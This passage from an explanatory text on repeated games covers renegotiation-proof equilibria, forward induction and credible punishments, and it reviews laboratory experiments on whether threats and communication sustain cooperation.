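Renegotiation also rules out some of the stranger equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, the couple's three-round plan began with a wasted evening and gave each of them 3. The punishments in that plan would survive renegotiation, since the person who did not deviate gets to go to their favourite event every time. The wasted evening would not survive, because before the first round both would rather agree to go to the concert twice and the match once, which gives her 5 and him 4.

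The next game has threats that survive and also help both players:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 3.5, 3.5 |

The stage game's pure-strategy equilibria are (A, A), which the row player prefers, and (B, B), which the column player prefers. At (C, C) each player gets 3.5, but either could get 5 by deviating, the row player to A and the column player to B.

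Suppose they play three rounds and plan to choose (C, C), then (A, A), then (B, B). If one of them deviates in round 1, they spend the other two rounds at the equilibrium that the deviator likes less:

| Round 1 | Rounds 2 and 3 | Row's total | Column's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | (A, A), then (B, B) | 3.5 + 4 + 1 = 8.5 | 3.5 + 1 + 4 = 8.5 |
| Row deviates to A | (B, B) twice | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 |
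| Column deviates to B | (A, A) twice | 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |

If the row player deviates, she gains 1.5 in round 1 and loses 3 afterwards. She would then like to go back to (A, A) followed by (B, B), but the column player gets 8 from the punishment and would get only 5 from her proposal. Since 8 is the most he can get in any pure-strategy equilibrium of the last two rounds, she cannot propose one that he would prefer. If he deviates, she has the same reason to refuse his proposal.

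The players also must not both prefer another equilibrium to the plan itself. In every pure-strategy equilibrium, their combined payoff over the last two rounds is 10, and no cell in the table adds up to more than 7. Their combined payoff over three rounds therefore can't exceed 17. The plan gives them 17, so no other pure-strategy equilibrium is better for both. Choosing a stage equilibrium in every round would give them a combined payoff of only 15.

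This game also has a mixed stage equilibrium, which gives each player an expected payoff of 0.8. It would be a slightly harsher punishment than either pure equilibrium, but both players would do better at (A, A) or (B, B), so they would agree to switch to one of those instead.

### What survives in a long game?

Benoit and Krishna prove that as the number of rounds grows, the set of renegotiation-proof payoffs approaches either a single point or an unbroken stretch of the efficient frontier, which consists of the payoff pairs that the players can't both improve on. The set shrinks to a single point in the three-action game, where the average is always (3, 3).

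The folk theorem allows very wasteful average payoffs. If players can renegotiate, however, then in the limit as the number of rounds grows, either no wasteful average payoff is possible or only one average payoff is possible, which may be wasteful.

Farrell and Maskin, describing an earlier version of this work, say that the efficient case is generic, so it holds for almost all games. That can't be true when all stage games are considered. If we change every payoff in the three-action game very slightly, (D, D) is still the best stage equilibrium for both players and the only one that survives. The result is again a single point at which both players get less than they would at (C, C).

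In some games, renegotiation makes cooperation come and go. In Ray's example, a lender charges 10% interest, and a borrower who defaults pays a fixed penalty of 110. The lender decides whether the money goes into a good project, which earns the borrower 32% after interest, or a bad one, which earns 10%. The lender gets the same interest from both.

In the last round, the lender can safely lend 100, because repaying 110 costs the borrower no more than the penalty for defaulting. Either project is acceptable in that round, so the lender can threaten to choose the bad one if the borrower defaults in the round before. The bad project would cost the borrower 22, so the lender can safely lend 120 in the earlier round. The borrower would then owe 132, and defaulting would also cost 132 (110 + 22).

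Now suppose that the bad project can't absorb more than 110. With two rounds left, choosing that project would mean making a smaller loan. Both parties would be worse off, so they would agree not to choose it. The lender therefore has no credible threat when three rounds are left, and the loan falls back to 100. The bad project can absorb a loan of that size, so the threat works again when four rounds are left. Over six rounds, the loans are 120, 100, 120, 100, 120 and 100. The last loan is 100 because only the fixed penalty backs it, while the two earlier loans of 100 are due to the lack of a credible threat.

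### Making the deviator pay

An infinitely repeated game has no last round to start from. Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations gives both players more than another does. This rules out the usual trigger strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, because both players would rather return to cooperation than defect forever.

Players can still sustain cooperation even if they are free to agree to skip a punishment. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 3, and a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. After a deviation, the deviator cooperates for one round while the other player defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If the deviator refuses, the punishment starts again. During the punishment the deviator gets 0 and the other player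 gets 5, which is more than the 4 from mutual cooperation, so the other player won't agree to skip it.

The hard part is making the deviator accept the 0. Refusing yields 3 now but delays the return to cooperation by a round, which lowers the deviator's later payoff by 4δ. The deviator therefore accepts if δ is at least 3/4. In a finite prisoner's dilemma, nobody would accept the 0 in the last round, so by backward induction the plan would fail in every earlier round too.

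Farrell and Maskin also give general conditions for payoffs to be weakly renegotiation-proof. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) uses the same definition and reports that in 2019 Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found an incorrect or missing step in part of the proof, for one class of games. We can check the penance plan directly, so it doesn't depend on that step.

The definition compares an equilibrium only with itself, so defecting for ever, whatever happens, also satisfies it. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version requires that no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium be better for both players, but in some games no equilibrium meets this requirement. Farrell and Maskin also doubt that either version suits games with more than two players, where some players could renegotiate without the others.

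### Can players start again after a breach of trust?

All these definitions assume that players who have seen an agreement fail can immediately make another and believe in it. Catonini (2019), in *Self-enforcing agreements and forward induction reasoning*, argues that people often keep agreements because they fear that a deviation would end coordinated play altogether, not necessarily because they expect everyone to move together to a worse equilibrium.

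Fear of that kind could be enough to deter defection in the three-action game. Suppose a player considering defecting in the first of two rounds isn't sure whether the other would respond with D or P. If the chance of D is p, the defector can expect a total of 5 + 3p by playing D in round 2. This is more than the 7 from cooperating only if p is above 2/3, so even a player who thought D slightly more likely than P would cooperate.

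The doubt has to be reasonable, though, and here the payoffs favour forgiveness. The player who was cheated does better with D than with P as long as the chance that the defector will play D is more than 1/4, so she doesn't have to trust him much. Even if she thinks he is entirely selfish, she can believe him when he says he will play D, because he has no reason to lie about his plans. If he says D but intends to play P, he gets 0 if she believes him and plays D, when he could have had 1 by telling her he would play P.

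Another reply is that the original agreement may keep some of its force. Farrell and Maskin describe work by DeMarzo and by Asheim in which a social norm supports that agreement and any player can later insist on returning to it. In Asheim's version, a player may refuse to forgive because the other could accept the new agreement, cheat again and then invoke the norm, under which this second offence goes unpunished. This gives players a reason to carry out a punishment that hurts them both, but only if there are later rounds in which to invoke the norm. It can't support a punishment in the last round, and every threat in a finite game ultimately depends on what players would do in that round.

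### What a deviation tells the other player

A threat can fail even if the players never talk again. In *Non-binding agreements in dynamic games with complete information*, Catonini (2011) considers two players, Ann and Bob, in a two-round game much like the three-action game. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, a lone defector gets 6, (D, D) gives each player 3 and (P, P) gives each player 1. Ann and Bob agree to cooperate in round 1 and play (D, D) in round 2, with (P, P) in round 2 as the punishment for defecting. Bob defects in round 1.

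Ann can no longer believe both that Bob is rational and that he expected her to carry out the whole agreement. What she does next depends on which belief she gives up:

- She may decide that he acted irrationally but will still follow the rest of the agreement. She then expects P from him and plays P herself, so the threat works.
- She may decide that he is rational and trusted her to cooperate in round 1, but doubted that she would punish him. He would have had 5 + 3 = 8 by complying. After defecting, he gets at most 6 + 1 = 7 if he plays P, so he can only have hoped for 6 + 3 = 9. She therefore expects D and plays D.

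If Bob foresees the second response, he defects. This reasoning is called forward induction, in which players treat past moves as deliberate and infer from them what someone intends to do next. Subgame perfection lets Ann treat the defection as a mistake that reveals nothing about Bob's plans. Catonini finds it more appealing for her to keep believing that he is rational, but shows that this belief alone isn't enough for her to infer his plans. She must also believe that he expected her to keep to the agreed path.

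Catonini builds on Osborne's condition for a "convincing deviation". Among other things, it requires that only one continuation could leave the deviator at least as well off as before, so the other player knows what the deviator is aiming for. The threats in the game with A, B and C are safer in this respect. A row player who deviates in round 1 could come out ahead with (A, A) twice or only once, so her move doesn't reveal which she wants. The column player also has a good reason not to go along with her, since he prefers (B, B).

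### Should the punisher have to benefit?

Another test of credibility leaves out negotiation and is based on each player's own payoff. It compares histories that leave the same game still to be played, such as any two histories of equal length in a repeated game. If a punishment makes a player's plan differ between two such histories, the change must not leave that player worse off.

The threat of (P, P) fails this test because a punisher who switches from D to P gets 1 instead of 3. In the game with A, B and C, the column player passes the test because he gets 8 if he punishes and 5 if he doesn't. But the row player also has to switch from A to B in round 2, which lowers her payoff over the last two rounds from 5 to 2. If the test applies to everyone whose actions change, the plan fails even though the column player prefers to carry it out.

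Applied that broadly, the test rules out most of the threats in the earlier sections, because a punished player usually has to change actions too. In the first two-round example, the row player responds to her punishment by moving from Up to Down, her best response to Right. That seems an odd reason to call the column player's threat not credible. The narrower version of the test, which applies only to the punisher, allows the threat because he gets 1 either way.

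## Do people respond to these threats in experiments?

Economists have paid volunteers to play these games in laboratories to see whether people punish or forgive a defector. The results are hard to interpret because people also cooperate in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where no threat is credible.

### Cooperation without a credible threat

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects. Subjects played the whole repeated game more than once and changed opponents between games. In two-round games, hardly anyone cooperated in round 1. First-round cooperation was low in four-round games and fell slightly with experience, but it rose with experience in games of eight or ten rounds. In most of the experiments, last-round cooperation was close to zero or soon became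 rare.

People cooperate more in longer games, although backward induction implies that length should make no difference. Embrey and colleagues find that much of this effect arises because a longer game makes it more worthwhile to take a chance on cooperating. This is simpler than the popular explanation that people can't reason backwards through ten rounds.

We can see this in the dilemma with payoffs of 4, 0, 5 and 3. Suppose a player can either always defect or cooperate until someone defects, and she thinks her opponent will do one of the same two things. Over T rounds, conditional cooperation earns her T − 2 more than always defecting if he is also a conditional cooperator, and 3 less if he always defects. In a four-round game, she should cooperate only if the chance that he is a conditional cooperator is at least 60%. In a ten-round game, about 27% is enough. Embrey and colleagues also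 ran a new experiment in which two of the games had different lengths but were equally favourable to cooperation by this measure. First-round cooperation was similar in both.

With practice, subjects settled on what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates as long as the other does, but defects from some chosen round onwards. Once subjects had learned to play this way, they began defecting in earlier and earlier rounds. Cooperation therefore unravelled, but so slowly in some games that simulations based on the subjects' learning still showed some cooperation after a great deal of experience. Beginners tend to switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, so learning a threshold strategy can at first delay their first defection. This helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether experience makes people defect sooner.

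Two players with threshold strategies cooperate for most of the game and defect at the end, just as players do under the threat of (P, P) in the three-action game. Cooperation alone therefore doesn't show that players are responding to a credible threat.

### What would count as evidence?

People may also cooperate for other reasons. In the model in *Cooperation over Finite Horizons*, some players are selfish and others reciprocate. The selfish players contribute to a public good early on to induce the reciprocal players to contribute later, and they have less reason to do so as the end approaches. *Revisiting strategic versus non strategic cooperation* notes that someone who stops cooperating when there are no later rounds may have been cooperating only for the sake of those rounds, or may be willing to cooperate whenever others do but expect the others to stop. *Facing the Grim Truth* lists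 further complications, including people's attitudes to risk and their cognitive limits, and removes several of them by having subjects play against robots.

To identify credible threats, experimenters need to see what happens after someone deviates. The last round is especially informative, because a player who punishes there can't be trying to influence anyone's later behaviour. Experimenters also need a matched game without the second equilibrium, to show how much people would have cooperated anyway.

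Either kind of evidence can mislead on its own. Angry people punish whether or not punishing is part of an equilibrium, and adding an action to a game may affect cooperation for reasons unrelated to equilibrium.

### Adding a second equilibrium

Angelova, Bruttel and colleagues (2013), in *Can subgame perfect equilibrium threats foster cooperation?*, compared ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas with extended ones. The extended games had a second pure stage equilibrium, so an equilibrium of the repeated game could include cooperation in every round but the last. This second equilibrium was strict in one version, meaning that a player who departs from it alone gets less, and weak in the other, where a player could depart from it at no loss. Subjects played each version over a short or a long horizon.

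The strict equilibrium raised cooperation rates and the weak one did not, whichever horizon the subjects faced. In an earlier version of the study, *Voluntary Cooperation Based on Equilibrium Retribution*, Bruttel, Güth and colleagues (2009) describe this result as quite surprising. As they had expected, subjects cooperated more when the horizon was longer.

The result is surprising because subgame perfection does not distinguish between the two versions. In the three-action game, for example, (P, P) gives each player 1, and a player who faces P gets 0 from any other action, so the equilibrium is strict. If (P, P) gave each player 0 instead, every action would give 0 against P and the equilibrium would be weak. The threat would still be credible by the formal definition, and it would be harsher, because a defector would lose 3 in the last round instead of 2.

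In the weak version, the player who has to carry out the punishment has no positive reason to do so. D earns her more than P if the defector plays C or D, and the same if he plays P, so any doubt about whether he will choose P is a reason not to punish. In the strict version, she does better with P if she is confident enough that he will choose it too. A potential defector who thinks this through has more to fear from the strict version, even though its punishment is milder.

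This explanation is plausible, but cooperation rates can't confirm it. Players may simply have found it easier to recognise the strict equilibrium as something both could expect.

### Does the punishment have to be credible?

Earlier experiments found that people respond to the threat of punishment even when no subgame-perfect equilibrium involves carrying it out. *On the credibility of punishment in finitely repeated social-dilemma games* (Bayer, 2019) cites experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which the opportunity to punish in this way considerably raised contributions to a public good. Bayer's own experiment tests whether making the punishment credible increases this effect.

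The subjects were 118 students in Adelaide. Some played an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with only the first two actions in this table. The others had all three. Each cell gives a player's own payoff:

| Own action | Other chooses C | Other chooses D | Other chooses P |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 0 | −4 |
| D | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| P | −1 | −1 | x |

In one version x was −5. P then earns less than D against every action, so (D, D) is the only stage equilibrium. In the other version x was −1, which makes (P, P) a second equilibrium. The subjects played five games of six rounds each, with a new opponent in each game.

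| | No punishment | Punishment, not an equilibrium | Punishment, an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative actions per game, out of 12 | 4.15 | 5.75 | 5.53 |
| P as a share of last-round choices | – | 16.7% | 23.7% |

Being able to punish increased cooperation by about the same amount in both versions. The increase over the ordinary dilemma is statistically significant at the 5% level in the first version and just misses that level in the second. Both averages are well below the ten cooperative actions that a pair would take if they cooperated until the last round. They also combine two distinct groups, pairs who cooperated nearly all the time and pairs who hardly cooperated at all. More than 35% of games in the ordinary dilemma contained at most one cooperative action, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other two versions.

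Punishment became more common as the game went on and peaked in the last round. Someone who punishes to change the other player's behavior should do it early, while there is still time to benefit. Bayer therefore attributes much of the punishment to a desire to retaliate. If players in the two versions were equally vengeful, equilibrium reasoning could account for only 7 of the 23.7 percentage points in the last column.

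On this evidence, threats worked because some people carry them out, for reasons their monetary payoffs don't capture. That makes the threats believable, though not in the way subgame perfection requires. But punishment also provoked counter-punishment, and subjects who could punish ended up with less money overall than those who couldn't.

However, this comparison does not isolate credibility, because the two punishments also differ in severity. When x is −5, a player's best payoff against P is −4. When x is −1, the player can answer P with P and get −1. Compared with the 2 from (D, D), a last-round punishment lowers a defector's payoff by at least 6 in the first version and by as little as 3 in the second. Defecting against a cooperator gains 3, so the credible threat was only just large enough to deter a defection in round 5, and any benefit from its credibility may have offset its mildness.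 A better test would keep the payoff from the best reply to P the same in both versions and vary only whether P is a best response to P.

Bayer's results also fit poorly with those of Angelova and colleagues. If having a way to retaliate is enough to increase cooperation, the weak equilibrium should have increased it too, assuming it gave players an equally effective way to hurt each other.

### Do people think of making threats?

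In these two experiments, players had to work out for themselves that one equilibrium could serve as a punishment for leaving the other. Real conspirators often state the threat explicitly. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) quotes a document from a European cartel case in which Finnish wood pulp producers said they would respect a Spanish firm's dominance in Spain if it raised its prices elsewhere, and would reconsider if it didn't.

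Their experiment has two rounds, in which two players each choose a Low, Medium or High price. The payoffs change between rounds, so this isn't strictly a repeated game, but threats work in the same way. Each cell gives a player's own payoff in round 1, followed by the payoff from the same prices in round 2:

| Own price | Other chooses Low | Other chooses Medium | Other chooses High |
|---|---|---|---|
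| Low | 15, then 30 | 54, then 56 | 54, then 56 |
| Medium | −24, then 4 | 45, then 90 | 114, then 96 |
| High | −24, then 4 | −24, then 4 | 60, then 120 |

In round 1, the only stage equilibrium is for both players to choose Low. In round 2, both choosing the same price is an equilibrium at any of the three prices, and both prefer higher prices.

If both choose High twice, each gets 180. A player who undercuts with Medium in round 1 gets 114 immediately, and the total then depends on how the two coordinate in round 2:

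- High, as if nothing had happened: 234
- Medium: 204
- Low: 144

Only the harshest response deters undercutting. It is also costly to the punisher, who gets 30 in round 2 instead of 120.

The 346 subjects played this game up to 20 times, with a new opponent each time. They could not communicate during the first ten games, and cooperation fell. In round 1 of the first game, 12% of subjects chose High. By the tenth game, 4% did, and 86% chose Low.

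From the eleventh game on, some subjects could send messages. One group could suggest prices only for round 1. A second group could also suggest prices for round 2 and make them depend on what happened in round 1. Cooperation rose sharply in both groups and then faded, and in the second group only 12% chose High in the final game. The second group could have made a credible threat with the messages available, but the punishments they proposed were too mild to make undercutting unprofitable.

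A third group could chat freely before round 1. Their cooperation also declined at first, then recovered, and by the last game 72% chose High. Over the same period, more of them began to threaten each other.

Even so, only 14% of conversations in this group included an explicit threat to choose Low after cheating, while 94% included a proposal to choose High in round 2. Cooper and Kühn define cheating as choosing Low or Medium after agreeing on High. Players cheated 10% of the time when someone had made such a threat and 35% when nobody had.

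People who make threats may differ from people who don't, so Cooper and Kühn used a regression to control for the other messages in each conversation and for how both players had behaved in the first ten games. Receiving an explicit threat reduced the probability of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points. No other kind of message, including promises and appeals to mutual benefit, had a significant effect on the player who received it. Players who sent a threat were themselves 40 percentage points less likely to cheat, but Cooper and Kühn don't interpret this as causal, since a player could decide on both the message and the price beforehand.

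Even in this group, cheating paid better than complying on average, but complying paid better when a player had sent or received a credible threat. This is some of the most direct evidence that credible threats work as the theory describes, although the threats were not randomly assigned and the experiment had no matched game without the extra equilibria.

### Do people carry them out?

Cooper and Kühn also looked at players who had kept an agreement to choose High in round 1, and recorded how many of them chose High again in round 2:

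| Messages allowed | If the other player also kept it | If the other player cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions for round 1 | 90% | 9% |
| Suggestions for both rounds | 99% | 33% |
| Chat before round 1 | 97% | 45% |
| Chat before each round | 100% | 65% |

Many people punish even when it lowers their own payoff. But the groups that punished most often also cooperated least. In the two groups with limited messages, so many players cheated that trusting an agreement was likely to lower a player's payoff. Refusing to choose High again is also not always enough punishment, because a cheater still gains overall if both players then choose Medium.

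In *Communication and Cooperation* (2016), Cooper and Kühn repeated most of these treatments at another university and found the same ranking, with more cooperation overall. With free chat, nearly everyone there cooperated from the start. Threats again became more common over time, but there was no decline in cooperation for them to reverse.

The researchers also tested whether players with limited messages had failed to cooperate because they couldn't negotiate. In new treatments, players sent their suggestions in turn, once or twice each, so that one could accept the other's proposal. Players reached more agreements but cooperated no more than before. Of the pairs who agreed on a full plan for both rounds, 96% agreed to choose High in round 2 whatever happened in round 1, which gave neither player a reason to keep the agreement.

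The few players who made their suggestions conditional had much more success. After a pair agreed on High for round 1, a player followed through 44% of the time if neither final message was conditional, 70% if one was and 93% if both were. Even players who had agreed to choose High unconditionally often changed their minds after being undercut. In round 2, 82% of them chose High if the other player had chosen High in round 1, compared with 45% if the other had chosen Low. Cooper and Kühn conclude that people often punish cheaters but don't see the value of warning them.

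If the payoffs change between the rounds of a two-round game, players might not notice that the rounds are connected. So Cooper and Kühn added a third round, which let them give the first two the same payoffs apart from discounting. First-round cooperation changed little, but second-round choices depended more strongly on what the other player had done in the first round.

Cooper and Kühn contrast this with an experiment by Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel, in which subjects played four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and then a game with several equilibria. Play in the final game had little to do with how the first round had gone. Cooper and Kühn suspect that the results differ because the two studies set the payoffs in the final game differently, and they warn that experimenters can't count on players to connect the final game to the earlier rounds.

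### What happens when players can talk again?

The fourth group in Cooper and Kühn's first experiment could also chat between the two rounds. Both players prefer High to the other equilibria in round 2, so renegotiation theory predicts that they will forgive any cheating and that cooperation in round 1 will therefore fail.

This prediction was right about punishment but wrong about cooperation. After one player had cheated, 89% of conversations before round 2 included a proposal that both choose High, and this group punished less than any other. By the fifth and sixth games with chat, cheating on an agreement raised a player's total by an average of 35. Yet cooperation was higher than in any other group and never declined.

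Cheating was profitable, so the fear of losing money in round 2 can't explain why so few people did it. Cooper and Kühn argue that the second chat gave victims another way to punish. In 57% of the conversations that followed cheating by one player, the victim told the cheater off, and in nearly half of them the cheater apologised. Scolding costs no money and may even be enjoyable, so a player has no reason to give it up in return for a better price. If people dislike being told off enough, the threat of it can deter them even in the last round of a game.

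*Credible communication and cooperation* reports a two-stage experiment with results closer to the theory. Talking before the game increased cooperation significantly less when players could also talk between the stages. Cooper and Kühn's contrary result comes from 76 subjects, and they didn't try to replicate it in their later study because chat before the game had already produced almost complete cooperation in that study. If reproaches explain Cooper and Kühn's result, the effect of renegotiation should depend on whether players can use the second conversation to express anger as well as to make a new deal.
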